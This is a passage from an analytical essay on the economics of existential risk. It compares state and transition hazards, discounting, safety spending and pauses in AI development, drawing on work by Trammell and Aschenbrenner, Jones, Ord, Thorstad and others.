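| 1 | × 2 | unchanged |
| 1.5 | × 2.8 | × 1.4 |
| 2 | × 4 | × 2 |

At ζ = 1, the risk from each new technology does not depend on how many others are being developed at the same time. Jones's Russian roulette model and Gan's step hazard both have this property. ζ would be above 1 if, for example, regulators could examine only a few new technologies a year and the rest went unchecked. It would be below 1 if researchers working on several dangerous technologies at once could learn from one another's near misses.

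Stopping technological progress has a different effect from slowing it down. If each doubling of technology adds 0.02 to cumulative risk, five doublings add 0.10 whether they take fifty years or five hundred. If a society stops for good after two doublings, the added risk is only 0.04. When all the danger comes from development, stopping is always the safest course, even if ζ is below 1 and slowing down raises the risk.

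### The growth rate with the least risk

In reality, both kinds of danger probably exist, and then neither stopping nor unlimited speed need be safest. The simplest way to combine them is to add the two hazards. Let s be the yearly state hazard and τ the yearly transition hazard at the present growth rate g. If ζ is above 1, the growth rate that minimizes the risk of any given advance is

g* = g × [s / ((ζ − 1)τ)]^(1/ζ).

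At that rate, the transition hazard equals s/(ζ − 1). Slower growth would increase state risk by more than it reduced transition risk, and faster growth would increase transition risk by more than it reduced state risk.

Suppose the state hazard is 0.1 percent a year, the transition hazard is 0.4 percent at 2 percent growth, and ζ is 2. The table shows what happens while technology doubles once.

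| Growth rate | Years to double | Yearly state hazard | Yearly transition hazard | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 139 | 0.1% | 0.025% | 0.17 |
| 1% | 69 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.14 |
| 2% | 35 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.17 |
| 4% | 17 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.29 |

The yearly hazard is lowest when technology does not grow at all, but without growth a society never gets past the danger. The safest growth rate here is 1 percent, half the present rate, though this result is very sensitive to the assumptions. The safest rate would be 4.6 percent if ζ were 1.1, and 6.3 percent if ζ were 2 but the transition hazard at present growth were only 0.01 percent.

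The risk-minimizing growth rate is central to the December 2025 version of the paper. In the abstract, Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe this rate as "typically positive" and say it "may easily be high". They write that when growth is below this rate, technological development involves no trade-off between consumption and cumulative risk, because faster growth raises consumption and lowers the risk.

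In 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, Web Smith quotes a passage from the body of that version. The passage explains that the safest rate can be finite if transition risk rises more than proportionally with speed, but that it stays positive as long as there is any state risk. Smith concludes that slowing down usually makes catastrophe more likely, but this does not follow. A positive safest rate means that permanent stagnation is not the safest option, but the world may already be growing faster than the safest rate, as in the table, and slowing down would then lower the risk. Determining whether growth is above or below the safest rate would require estimates of ζ and both hazards.

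### Why an impatient planner may still prefer to go slowly

Even when acceleration lowers cumulative risk, it brings the remaining risk sooner. Cumulative risk gives equal weight to a catastrophe in ten years and one in a thousand years, but a planner who discounts the future would much prefer the later one. In their January 2025 slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner remark that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology.

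Suppose the annual hazard of catastrophe is 0.1 percent for fifty years, 1 percent for the next twenty, and zero after that. At double speed, society gets through the first period in 25 years and the second in ten. The cumulative hazard falls from 0.25 to 0.125, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 22 to 12 percent.

Now suppose that yearly welfare is constant as long as civilization lasts. A catastrophe t years away destroys a share e^(−ρt) of the discounted value of the future. For small risks, the expected loss is roughly each year's hazard times that share, added up over all years:

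L = ∫ δ × e^(−ρt) dt.

| Discount rate ρ | Loss at normal speed | Loss at double speed | Loss if only the dangerous period runs at double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 12.5% | 15% |
| 1% a year | 14.9% | 9.6% | 9.7% |
| 3% a year | 5.9% | 5.8% | 4.5% |
| 5% a year | 2.9% | 3.7% | 2.5% |

At a discount rate of 1 percent, doubling the speed of progress cuts the loss by a third. At 3 percent it makes almost no difference, and at 5 percent it increases the loss. Doubling the speed halves the length of the dangerous period, but it also moves the midpoint of that period from year 60 to year 30. At 5 percent, this makes a catastrophe at the midpoint count 4.5 times as much, which outweighs the benefit of a shorter period.

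The approximation slightly overstates the losses, because civilization can end only once. The exact losses are 13.4 and 9.1 percent at a discount rate of 1 percent, about 5.5 percent for both speeds at 3 percent, and 2.7 and 3.5 percent at 5 percent.

Running the whole path slightly faster reduces a danger's contribution to the discounted loss only if that danger is less than 1/ρ years away, where ρ is the annual discount rate. A planner who discounts at 2 percent benefits from hurrying through dangers less than fifty years away, but not from hurrying towards more distant ones.

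Impatient planners do best to approach the danger at normal speed and then move through it quickly, as the last column of the table shows. At discount rates of 3 and 5 percent, this plan has a lower discounted loss than double speed throughout, even though its cumulative risk is higher, at 0.15.

Such a planner may even prefer never to approach the danger. If technology stops today, the hazard stays at 0.1 percent forever and the discounted loss is δ/(ρ + δ). That is 9.1 percent at a discount rate of 1 percent, 3.2 percent at 3 percent and 2.0 percent at 5 percent. With constant welfare, anyone who discounts at more than about half a percent would rather stop permanently than continue at normal speed, even though stopping makes catastrophe eventually certain.

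A higher peak hazard makes the conflict worse. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, an EA Forum discussion, a commenter doubts that acceleration still helps if the peak is high enough, as it might be with advanced AI. Acceleration does still lower cumulative risk. If the hazard in the dangerous period is 10 percent a year instead of 1 percent, doubling the speed of progress raises the chance of survival from 13 to 36 percent. But at a discount rate of 1 percent, it reduces the expected loss only from 50 to 48 percent, while stopping now would reduce it to 9 percent. The commenter is therefore right if the planner discounts and can really stop.

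Firms racing to develop a dangerous technology make a related comparison. In the main model of *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the danger ends when firms stop, so raising the hazard by the same amount at every level of technology always shortens the race. An extension instead assumes that firms that stop still face the hazard of the technology they have reached, so they discount their profits at their ordinary rate plus the hazard rate. Even a severe hazard then gives a firm no reason to stop if continuing would not raise it. Raising the hazard by the same amount at every level now prolongs the race, because firms with a shorter expected future have less to lose by continuing.

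### What consumption gains add

The example so far has left out higher consumption, the main attraction of faster growth. If consumption grows by 2 percent a year at normal speed and 4 percent at double speed, and we use Jones's value of life with γ = 2, doubling the speed raises total discounted welfare at all three positive discount rates in the table, by 7.3 percent at ρ = 1 percent, 2.7 percent at 3 percent and 1.6 percent at 5 percent.

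At the 5 percent rate, the change in danger alone would have lowered welfare by 0.8 percent, but the consumption gains outweigh this loss. Stopping permanently is also no longer attractive at 3 and 5 percent, because it gives up all future growth. If both hazards were three times as high, the gains and losses from double speed would nearly cancel at 5 percent. An impatient planner would therefore favor acceleration for the added consumption, and a patient planner would favor it largely for safety.

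Impatience reduces the weight of both distant gains and distant dangers, so its overall effect can go either way. Growiec and Prettner model a hazard that rises with consumption, and they call time preference "a double-edged sword" when γ is around or below 1.

For people now alive, mortality has a similar effect to discounting. With a yearly death rate of 1/40, constant welfare and no time preference, doubling the speed of progress lowers their expected loss from 7.4 to 6.6 percent. If they also discount at 2 percent, doubling the speed raises the loss from 3.4 to 4.1 percent, because the danger arrives while more of them are still alive. Bostrom's planner favors moving faster because the new technology would lengthen people's lives, which this example leaves out.

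### Safety that improves with the calendar

In the state-risk model, everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. But some protections may take a certain number of years, however fast technology advances. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in the December 2024 version, in which the hazard is A × (1 + t)^(−2). Technology, A, raises the hazard, while safety measures lower it on a fixed schedule. If A grows like the square root of 1 + t, cumulative risk is 2 and civilization has a 14 percent chance of surviving. If technology accelerates so that A grows like (1 + t)^1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

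The table of discounted losses can also illustrate safety that improves with time. Suppose safety work lowers every hazard by 5 percent a year, regardless of technology. The factor e^(−0.05t) then multiplies the hazard itself, so cumulative risk has the same formula as discounted loss at ρ = 5 percent. Doubling the speed raises cumulative risk from 0.029 to 0.037, even without discounting. If safety improves by only 1 percent a year, doubling the speed still lowers cumulative risk, from 0.149 to 0.096. The effect of doubling the speed therefore depends on how quickly safety improves independently of technology.

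*Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a study of how regulators should pace a risky technology, points out that laws, institutions, and technical remedies such as vaccines and AI safety research take time to develop. In its model, a harmful technology can become harmless over time, but this happens more slowly if the technology is already in wide use. Slower expansion therefore gives people more time to find a remedy and makes it easier to find.

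*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes two AI firms whose danger depends on how far their capabilities exceed a safety threshold. Firms that advance exactly in step with the threshold run no risk. Once they are above it, pausing lowers the danger only if the threshold rises in the meantime.

Gan's scenario illustrates how much safety progress a slowdown needs. It starts from the AI Futures Project's judgment that the most dangerous period of AI development would last 18 months at full speed and carry a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, or a cumulative risk of 1.39. If half of that is state risk and half is transition risk with ζ = 1, spreading the same progress evenly over 30 months raises the state half by two-thirds. Cumulative risk then rises to 1.85 and the chance of catastrophe to 84 percent. The extra year would have to cut the average hazard by a quarter just to offset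 the longer exposure.

### Whether progress brings the end nearer

Ord (2024) argues in *On the value of advancing progress* that the usual case for faster progress depends on how humanity ends. If nothing else changes, advancing all progress by a year gives people every later improvement a year earlier. But faster progress may also bring humanity's end forward.

Forethought's online edition of *On the Value of Advancing Progress* compares two cases. In the first, humanity ends on a fixed date, for reasons unrelated to progress. Advancing progress by a year then replaces a year at today's quality of life with a year at the final quality, which could be much higher. In the second, advancing progress by a year also brings the end a year closer, for instance because some powerful technology inevitably causes extinction soon after its discovery. Without discounting, humanity then loses the equivalent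 of one year at today's quality of life.

Ord's question matters less if the planner discounts and the end is far away. The table again uses Jones's value of life with γ = 2 and 2 percent growth. It shows the value of advancing progress by one year, measured in years of present welfare.

| Discount rate and end date | End date fixed | End comes a year sooner |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting, end in about 1,000 years | +0.17 | −1.00 |
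| 1% a year, end in about 1,000 years | +0.11 | +0.11 |
| 1% a year, end in about 100 years | +0.11 | −0.32 |

A planner who discounts at 1 percent hardly cares whether civilization lasts 1,000 years or 999, and so favours faster progress whether or not it brings the end a year closer. If the end is only a century away, losing a year matters, and faster progress is good or bad depending on whether it hastens the end.

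Neither of Ord's cases matches state risk, where faster progress can prevent the end altogether. Ord's earlier *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* distinguishes an advancement, which moves the whole future forward by a fixed period, from a speed-up, which makes everything happen at a faster rate. In the example with constant welfare and a discount rate of 1 percent, doubling the speed cut the loss from 14.9 to 9.6 percent. An advancement that skips ten of the quiet years raises it to 15.4 percent, because the dangerous period comes sooner but lasts just as long. Both policies lower cumulative risk, but they have opposite effects on discounted welfare.

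Ord concludes that the general case for advancing progress does not stand, because we know too little about how progress affects extinction. He suggests either learning more about this effect or advancing some kinds of progress relative to others.

Delaying a dangerous technology or speeding up a protective one can reduce total risk without making the danger start sooner. Suppose a tool for engineering pathogens creates a hazard of 1 percent a year until a vaccine arrives twenty years later, for a cumulative risk of 0.20. Doubling the speed of all technology halves this to 0.10 but also brings the tool forward. Delaying only the tool by ten years gives the same reduction and postpones the remaining danger. Bringing only the vaccine forward by fifteen years lowers cumulative risk to 0.05 and leaves the tool's arrival date unchanged. Leaving aside any other benefits of the tool, a planner would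 welcome either of these last two changes at any discount rate.

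## Safety paid for out of rising income

In the examples so far, the hazard depended only on technology and how fast it advanced. But people can also pay for protection or leave a dangerous invention unused, and they have more reason to do so as they grow richer.

Suppose γ is 1.5, and measure consumption in multiples of the level at which life is only just better than death. At a consumption of 9, giving up 1 percent lowers a person's utility by 0.0033 units, and a year of life is worth 1.33 units. If consumption rises to 36, giving up 1 percent lowers utility by half as much, while a year of life is worth 1.67 units. The value of a year of life therefore rises from four years of consumption to ten.

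### From health spending to extinction risk

Robert Hall and Charles Jones showed in 2007 that, under many standard assumptions about utility, as people get richer they increasingly prefer living longer to consuming more each day. Jones's *Life and Growth* (2016) applied the idea to dangerous technology. In its Russian roulette model, a planner with γ above 1 stops technological progress at a finite level. The stopping rule is the same as in his later AI model. If each 1 percent of growth carries a 0.02 percent chance of extinction, the planner stops when a year of life is worth fifty years of consumption. With γ = 2 and Jones's value of life, that happens when people are about seven times as rich as today.

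In a more detailed version of the model, people can buy lifesaving goods and researchers can choose what to invent. Work then shifts towards saving lives, and consumption grows more slowly than it could.

Aschenbrenner adapted this model to existential risk in a 2019 draft, which became a working paper in 2020. He made two changes. Consumption itself creates danger, and the danger depends on total spending instead of spending per person, because a pathogen that escapes from one laboratory threatens everyone. If C is total consumption and Z is the total output of safety goods, the yearly hazard is

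δ = δ̄ × C^ε × Z^(−η),

where δ̄ sets the overall size of the danger, ε measures how strongly consumption raises it, and η how strongly safety goods lower it. Workers and scientists can each serve either sector.

If society keeps the two sectors in fixed proportion, the hazard's growth rate is ε − η times the economy's. With ε = 1.5, η = 1 and an economy that grows by 3 percent a year, the hazard grows by 1.5 percent a year and doubles every 46 years.

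A planner would change the proportions over time. Suppose ε and η are both 1, γ is 1.5, and each sector could grow by 2 percent a year per person. The planner gradually moves almost all workers and scientists into safety. Consumption per person still grows by 1.3 percent a year because consumption technology keeps improving, and the hazard falls by 0.7 percent a year. Aschenbrenner shows that this happens at any positive discount rate, because life becomes more valuable relative to consumption however impatient people are.

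If ε is somewhat larger than η, the hazard first rises and then falls. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve and have long debated whether pollution follows one as countries develop. Aschenbrenner suggests that humanity may be in a "time of perils", able to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to pay much for safety. If ε is far larger than η, catastrophe is certain. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a post in a series about the paper, lists this dependence on ε and η among the conclusions that rest on contentious assumptions.

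### When the sacrifice begins

In their December 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner replace the two sectors with a single choice, the share x of potential consumption that people actually consume. Technology A grows at a fixed rate g, consumption is C = A·x, and the hazard is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β.

More advanced technology raises the hazard if x stays the same, because α is positive. Another assumption is that β is larger than both α and 1. Since β exceeds α, a society that develops better technology but keeps its old level of consumption becomes safer.

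A 1 percent cut in consumption lowers the hazard by about β percent. Let v be the discounted value of civilization's future. The planner balances the utility lost against the danger avoided, so that

C^(1−γ) = β × δ × v.

When people are poor, the left side is larger even if they consume everything they can. The planner then sacrifices no consumption, and the hazard rises by α × g a year. As technology advances, the left side shrinks while both the hazard and the value of the future grow. The planner starts sacrificing consumption once A^(−(α+γ−1)) has fallen to δ̄ × β × v, and from then on lowers x fast enough to reduce the hazard.

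Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate this with ρ and g at 2 percent, γ = 1.5, α = 1 and β = 2. Year 0 is 1949, and the present is year 75. They choose the remaining values so that the hazard today is about 0.1 percent a year, a year of life is worth four years of consumption, and the hazard starts to fall around year 100.

| Years from now | Potential consumption (today = 1) | Actual consumption | Share consumed | Yearly hazard |
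|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.11% |
| 25 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 100% | 0.18% |
| 125 | 12 | 3.5 | 29% | 0.11% |
| 225 | 90 | 7.6 | 8% | 0.07% |

After 225 years, people give up 92 percent of what they could consume and are still almost eight times as rich as today. The hazard takes about 130 years to return to its present level and eventually falls by only 0.4 percent a year. The probability of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65 percent.

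The sacrifice starts suddenly because of the formula chosen, a feature Trammell and Aschenbrenner call potentially unappealing. Real societies have spent something on safety while the danger was still growing. In one alternative formula, the first small sacrifices are extremely effective, so the planner makes some from the beginning and the hazard rises and falls smoothly. In another, safety comes from redundant safeguards that may fail independently. The hazard then eventually falls at a rate of g × (γ − 1), or 1 percent a year at the same values, and society gives up consumption more gradually.

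### Why the curvature of utility decides survival

The planner's rule, rearranged, gives the hazard directly once sacrifice has begun:

δ = C^(1−γ) / (β × v).

If γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, so the value of the future cannot exceed 1/[ρ(γ − 1)], which is 100 in the simulation. Consumption keeps growing exponentially, so C^(1−γ) and the hazard both shrink exponentially. Cumulative risk stays finite, so civilization has a chance of surviving indefinitely.

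Survival is possible at any positive ρ because the discount rate affects the limit on v, and therefore the size of the hazard, but not whether the hazard falls fast enough. Even a very impatient planner eventually becomes willing to pay for safety, because at high incomes extra consumption adds little to welfare.

At γ = 1, the value of the future grows only in proportion to time, so the hazard falls like 1/t and the cumulative hazard is infinite. With the simulation's other parameter values, the probability of survival eventually halves each time the elapsed time doubles. At a discount rate of 0.1 percent, it falls by only 3 percent per doubling. Catastrophe is eventually certain at both discount rates, but civilization lasts far longer at the lower one.

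When γ is below 1, extra consumption stays so attractive that the hazard levels off at a positive value. With γ = 0.8 and the other values unchanged, growth shortens civilization's expected life. The hazard settles at 0.2 percent a year, after which civilization lasts another 500 years on average. If technology stopped today, the hazard would stay at 0.11 percent a year and civilization would last about 930 years on average.

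Growth also has to be fast enough to keep cumulative risk finite. With γ = 1.5, the hazard falls in proportion to A^(−0.2), so technology must eventually grow faster than the fifth power of time. Exponential growth meets this condition. If technology instead advances by the same amount every year, catastrophe is certain to happen eventually, even though society keeps getting richer and safer.

### What an impatient planner gets wrong

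Survival may be possible at any discount rate, but its probability depends on the rate. The table shows the same model solved from today onwards at four rates.

| Discount rate ρ | Sacrifice begins | Highest hazard from now on | Chance of surviving indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | in 47 years | 0.27% | 50% |
| 2% a year | in 25 years | 0.18% | 65% |
| 1% a year | in 3 years | 0.11% | 78% |
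| 0.1% a year | at once | 0.02% | 96% |

The planner who discounts at 0.1 percent would immediately give up about 62 percent of consumption. Arrow rejected a zero discount rate because it led to similarly extreme sacrifices, but here the sacrifice raises the chance of survival to 31 percentage points above that of the planner who discounts at 2 percent.

An observer who discounts at 0.1 percent will therefore think the 2 percent planner is making a serious mistake. At a 2 percent discount rate, a small sacrifice today is worth less than half its cost, so the planner is right to decline it. But the observer values civilization's future about nineteen times as highly, so to the observer the same sacrifice is worth almost nine times its cost.

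### Growth as a substitute for patience

The observer could try to persuade the planner to care more about the future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that making the planner richer also increases spending on safety. In their example, technology jumps by 22 percent, which equals ten years of growth. Society skips ten years of hazard, which lowers cumulative risk by 0.011 and raises the chance of survival by 0.7 percentage points, from about 65 percent.

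They write that raising the level of technology by some proportion affects policy and survival much as cutting the discount rate ρ by the same proportion does. They conclude that a temporary halt in technological progress can do lasting damage comparable to that done by a permanent loss of concern for the future.

| Change made today | Chance of surviving indefinitely |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Technology jumps ahead by ten years (22%) | 66% |
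| ρ falls by the same proportion, from 2% to 1.64% | 69% |
| ρ falls from 2% to 1% | 78% |
| Growth rises permanently from 2% to 4% | 81% |

At the paper's own central values, its comparison is too generous to a one-off jump in technology. The cut in ρ raises the chance of survival by about four percentage points, more than five times as much as the jump does. Even long after the planner has begun giving up consumption for safety, the jump lowers the hazard by 4 percent and the cut in ρ lowers it by 15 percent. Higher technology does lead the planner to give up a larger share of consumption, but most of this extra effort only offsets the extra danger. According to an appendix to the paper, the two changes have equal effects when γ = 2 + α/(β − α), which is 3 in the simulation, twice the value the paper uses.

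Permanently doubling the growth rate raises the chance of survival slightly more than halving ρ does. Almost all of the gain comes from spending half as long at each level of technology. Policy matters mainly because it makes the future safe enough to be worth reaching sooner. Expecting a richer future also makes the planner more cautious in advance, an effect that Trammell and Aschenbrenner emphasize, but in this example it adds well under one percentage point to the chance of survival.

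### When progress itself is dangerous

Without policy, faster development raises cumulative transition risk if ζ, which measures how strongly the hazard responds to the speed of development, is above 1. A planner who can cut consumption will respond to the extra danger, and that response changes the threshold.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner now require β to exceed α + ζ, so that safety remains affordable. Once sacrifice is under way, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk as long as

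ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1).

With β = 2 and γ = 1.5, the threshold rises from 1 to 5. The table shows, for these values, the effect of briefly doubling the speed of progress.

| ζ | Cumulative risk without policy | Cumulative risk with policy | Consumption given up in response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 0.7 | × 0.5 | 13% |
| 1 | × 1 | × 0.6 | 24% |
| 1.5 | × 1.4 | × 0.6 | 34% |
| 2 | × 2 | × 0.7 | 43% |

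At ζ = 2, doubling the speed of progress would quadruple the yearly hazard without a cut in consumption. The planner cuts consumption by 43 percent during the acceleration, which limits the rise in the hazard to about a third. Because the dangerous period also lasts half as long, cumulative risk falls by a third instead of doubling.

The reversal therefore depends on the government nearly halving consumption at short notice. In the simulation, this sacrifice doesn't begin for 25 years, and until then the old threshold of 1 still applies. The formula also assumes that one safety measure can cover several experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that this is true of testing wastewater for new diseases but not of protective equipment, which every laboratory needs separately. They present the model to illustrate that policy can change the threshold, not as a general account of transition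 risk.

### Whether consumption is the right thing to restrain

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) questions whether the danger will ever fall far enough. The distant future makes preventing extinction astronomically valuable only if the danger is temporary. If every century carries the same risk, even eliminating this century's risk gains only the equivalent of one more century.

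*High risk, low reward*, a later version of the argument, counts the existential risk Kuznets curve among the best reasons to expect safety, but raises several doubts. In Aschenbrenner's model, consumption drives the danger. But people who worry about extinction mostly fear engineered pathogens and AI, and those dangers grow with technical ability, whether or not people consume more. Results about consumption need not hold for technology, which produces both consumption and safety.

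New safety technology can also be dangerous. More workers cannot stop a large asteroid without technology to deflect it, but that technology could also push asteroids towards Earth. In such cases, moving labor and research into safety may fail to reduce the risk.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that Thorstad criticizes an earlier draft and that their current model is robust to his objection. In the current model, the hazard does depend directly on technology, and a lower x can mean a ban or restriction on using an invention, such as dangerous AI, as well as less consumption.

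This answers the objection for dangers that come from using technology, but it works less well for knowledge that is dangerous no matter who has it. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, said that once people know how to build a certain level of AI, the damage may be done whether they build one or a hundred. A society could then hold its consumption constant and still become less safe as knowledge spreads.

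The assumption that β exceeds α rules this out. If technology doubles and consumption stays the same, the hazard changes by a factor of 2^(α−β). It halves when α = 1 and β = 2, but rises by 41 percent when α = 2 and β = 1.5. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that in the second case catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls towards zero. Whether Thorstad's objection holds therefore depends on the relative size of α and β.

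The evidence on that question is thin. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley have estimated how much risk well-chosen safety spending would remove, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that this implies a β of at least 87. That is far above any α they consider, but the estimate applies only to the first fraction of a percent of consumption given up for safety. It provides little evidence about whether much larger sacrifices would keep reducing the risk from more advanced technology, which long-run survival requires.

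### Governments that do too little

Unlike the planner, governments do not act for the whole world. Thorstad points out that safety is a global public good, so each country would prefer others to pay for it, and that short election cycles and cognitive biases lead governments to neglect it further. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that current policy is far from optimal even at a conventional discount rate.

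Suppose a government in the simulation counts only a fifth of the loss from a catastrophe, because the rest would fall on other countries. It then starts making sacrifices for safety after 80 years instead of 25, the hazard peaks at 0.5 percent a year, and the chance of survival drops from 65 to about 25 percent. Growth still isn't harmful in this case, because the ten-year jump in technology raises the chance of survival by 0.3 percentage points.

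Acceleration becomes harmful if it makes governments sufficiently more careless. Once governments are sacrificing consumption for safety, doubling the speed of progress would raise cumulative risk only if it reduced the weight they give to the loss from a catastrophe by more than about 58 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the same point qualitatively, writing that slowing down lowers cumulative risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough. One forum commenter worried about competition between states, and an arms race could conceivably cause such a failure. If governments never respond, the hazard keeps rising with technology, and faster growth only brings catastrophe sooner.

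### Growth that outruns policy

The model's planner also adjusts to new technology instantly. Another commenter objected that advanced AI might arrive within 50 to 100 years, before rising wealth had made anyone safer. In the simulation, the hazard is still above its present level a century from now. One reply was that the timescale depends on the growth rate, and that early AI would probably come with much faster growth. At 30 percent growth a year, the hazard would return to its present level in about nine years instead of 130.

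Laws and institutions might not keep up. At the simulation's values, the planner lowers x by about 0.6 percent for every 1 percent of growth once sacrifice is well under way. Suppose governments instead set x to suit the technology of L years ago. The hazard is then higher by a factor of e^(1.2gL), while the time spent at each level of technology is still proportional to 1/g. Cumulative risk over a given stretch of technology is therefore proportional to

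e^(1.2gL) / g,

which is lowest at a growth rate of g = 1/(1.2L).

If governments take ten years to adapt to new technology, the safest growth rate is about 8 percent a year. Growth of 30 percent would nearly double cumulative risk compared with growth of 2 percent. If governments take forty years, the safest rate is 2.1 percent, roughly the present one, and any substantial acceleration raises the risk. Growth of 30 percent would be safest only if governments adapted within about three years.

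## Spending on safety compared with slowing down

A planner who fears that technology is advancing faster than protection against its dangers can spend more on safety work or slow the technology down. Spending on safety uses income that people could have consumed, while delay means they go without the technology's benefits in the meantime. Delay alone often does little to reduce danger, so its value depends mainly on the safety work that people do while they wait.

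### What people now alive would pay

Jones begins with the Covid-19 pandemic. The disease killed about 0.3 percent of the people it threatened, and Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's GDP in response. Many experts think the danger from advanced AI over the next decade is at least as large. Jones uses the pandemic to show that people will make large sacrifices for their own safety, whether or not they care about future generations. He does not claim that giving up 4 percent was the right response, and he notes that the pandemic was fairly short.

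In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley also argue from the interests of the living. For the next hundred years, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates a 10 percent risk of an AI catastrophe, 3 percent of an engineered pandemic and 5 percent of a full-scale nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley combine these into a risk of about 17 percent a century, or 1.85 percent a decade if it is spread evenly. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and the world's population is projected to stay below 9 billion until 2035. An American's chance of dying in one within ten years is therefore about 1 percent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

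If a life is valued at $10 million, the usual American figure, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). The risk estimate comes from expert judgement, since no catastrophe of this size has ever happened, but Shulman and Thornley point out that many safety measures would be worth their cost even if the risk were much lower.

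They think governments should avoid arguing from the value of future generations, because that argument would justify policies voters would never accept. If the loss of all future people is overwhelmingly bad, a government should demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which is already standard practice, avoids this problem. They would add measures that mainly help later generations, such as refuges from which civilization could recover, only if people now alive were willing to pay for them.

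### How much of GDP to spend

To turn a willingness to pay into a budget, a planner also needs to know how much safety the money buys. In Jones's model, the best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η × P × L.

P is the remaining risk of extinction. η is the percentage by which that risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. L is the value of people's remaining lives divided by what they consume during the period of spending.

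Jones assumes a one-time risk of 1 percent, ten years from now. Spending can affect only half of it. Spending a year's GDP would halve that part, and each further year's GDP would halve what remains of it. If people place no weight on future generations, he finds that the best plan is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the total risk from 1 to 0.67 percent. Changing one assumption at a time gives optimal spending from 5.9 percent of GDP, if spending can affect only a fifth of the risk, to 29.5 percent, if people also care about one future generation as large as their own. In ten million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, though it was zero in a third of them.

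These budgets, at least in Jones's March 2025 draft, are too high given his own valuation of life. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP each year for ten years costs almost 1.6 years of GDP and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. He values a life ten years from now at about 120 years of consumption, so the reduction is worth only 0.4 years of consumption, a quarter of its cost. The budgets are too high because he divides the value of life by one year's consumption, although people pay for safety for ten years. L should therefore be ten times smaller.

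With this correction, 15.8 percent is the right budget for a risk of 10 percent, not 1 percent. At a 1 percent risk, the first dollar buys only 42 cents' worth of safety, so a planner who counts only the living would spend nothing until the risk reached about 2.4 percent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At 5 percent, the best budget is 8.3 percent of GDP a year, so his argument for large spending still holds if the researchers are right about the danger.

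The table repeats the corrected calculation for several planners. For those who count future generations, it assumes a constant population, no other dangers, and a year of life worth 4.5 years of consumption, which comes from spreading Jones's $10 million over forty years.

| Planner | Yearly spending at a 1% risk | Yearly spending at a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only people now alive, ρ = 1% | 0 | 8% of GDP |
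| Counts all generations, ρ = 4% | 0 | 3% |
| Counts all generations, ρ = 2% | 0 | 13% |
| Counts all generations, ρ = 1% | 4% | 21% |
| Counts all generations, ρ = 0.1% | 29% | 45% |

A planner who counts future generations but discounts at 4 percent would spend less on safety than one who ignores them and discounts at 1 percent. At 4 percent, the planner discounts nearly all of later generations' welfare, so counting them adds little.

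Despite the zeros, some safety measures may be worthwhile for the living at a 1 percent risk. Jones assumes in the formula that even the first dollar has quite a small effect, but some projects may be far more effective. A programme that costs 0.1 percent of GDP a year for ten years is worth its cost to people now alive if it removes at least 0.8 percent of a 1 percent risk. Shulman and Thornley's argument is about selected projects of this kind.

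They also claim that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one based on strong concern for the distant future. This is true if the cheap projects do most of the possible good, but not in the corrected model. In that model, a 5 percent risk falls to 3.9 percent if people pay only for their own safety and to 2.6 percent if they discount the future at 0.1 percent.

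### What a pause buys

Proposals to slow AI development raise the same question of effectiveness. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four ways for the American government to do it:

- Companies stop improving their best models for a time, for instance by using all their computing power to serve customers.
- They reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, such as 70 and 25 percent.
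- They use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to help with AI research.
- They stay below a monthly cap on existential risk, as judged by outside assessors.

The group thinks the last option would be best if regulators could carry it out well, because it rewards companies for reducing danger rather than merely for going slowly. It is also the most exposed to poor judgement and political pressure.

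Gan models these proposals. In his main scenario, a month of safety research at the usual rate adds enough knowledge to lower all later hazard by 8.3 percent. If m is the rate at which safety knowledge grows during a pause, H is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of running the current model, then a short pause lowers the total risk if

m × H > w.

A pause in which nobody learns anything has m = 0 and only adds exposure. At the start of the dangerous period, m is 0.086, H is 1.386 and w is 0.0024, so a month of waiting saves about fifty times as much hazard as it adds. Near the end, the current model is already dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce, so a pause with safety research at the usual rate raises the risk after month 15.9 of the 18-month period.

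The next table applies Gan's formula to a one-year pause at the start, after which the company follows its normal path exactly a year late.

| Use of the year | Learning speed (usual = 1) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | – | 75% |
| Nobody learns anything | 0 | 76% |
| All computing power serves customers | 0.5 | 57% |
| Safety research continues at its usual rate | 1 | 40% |
| Capability researchers' computing power goes to safety | 2.2 | 15% |
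| All computing power goes to safety | 2.7 | 9% |
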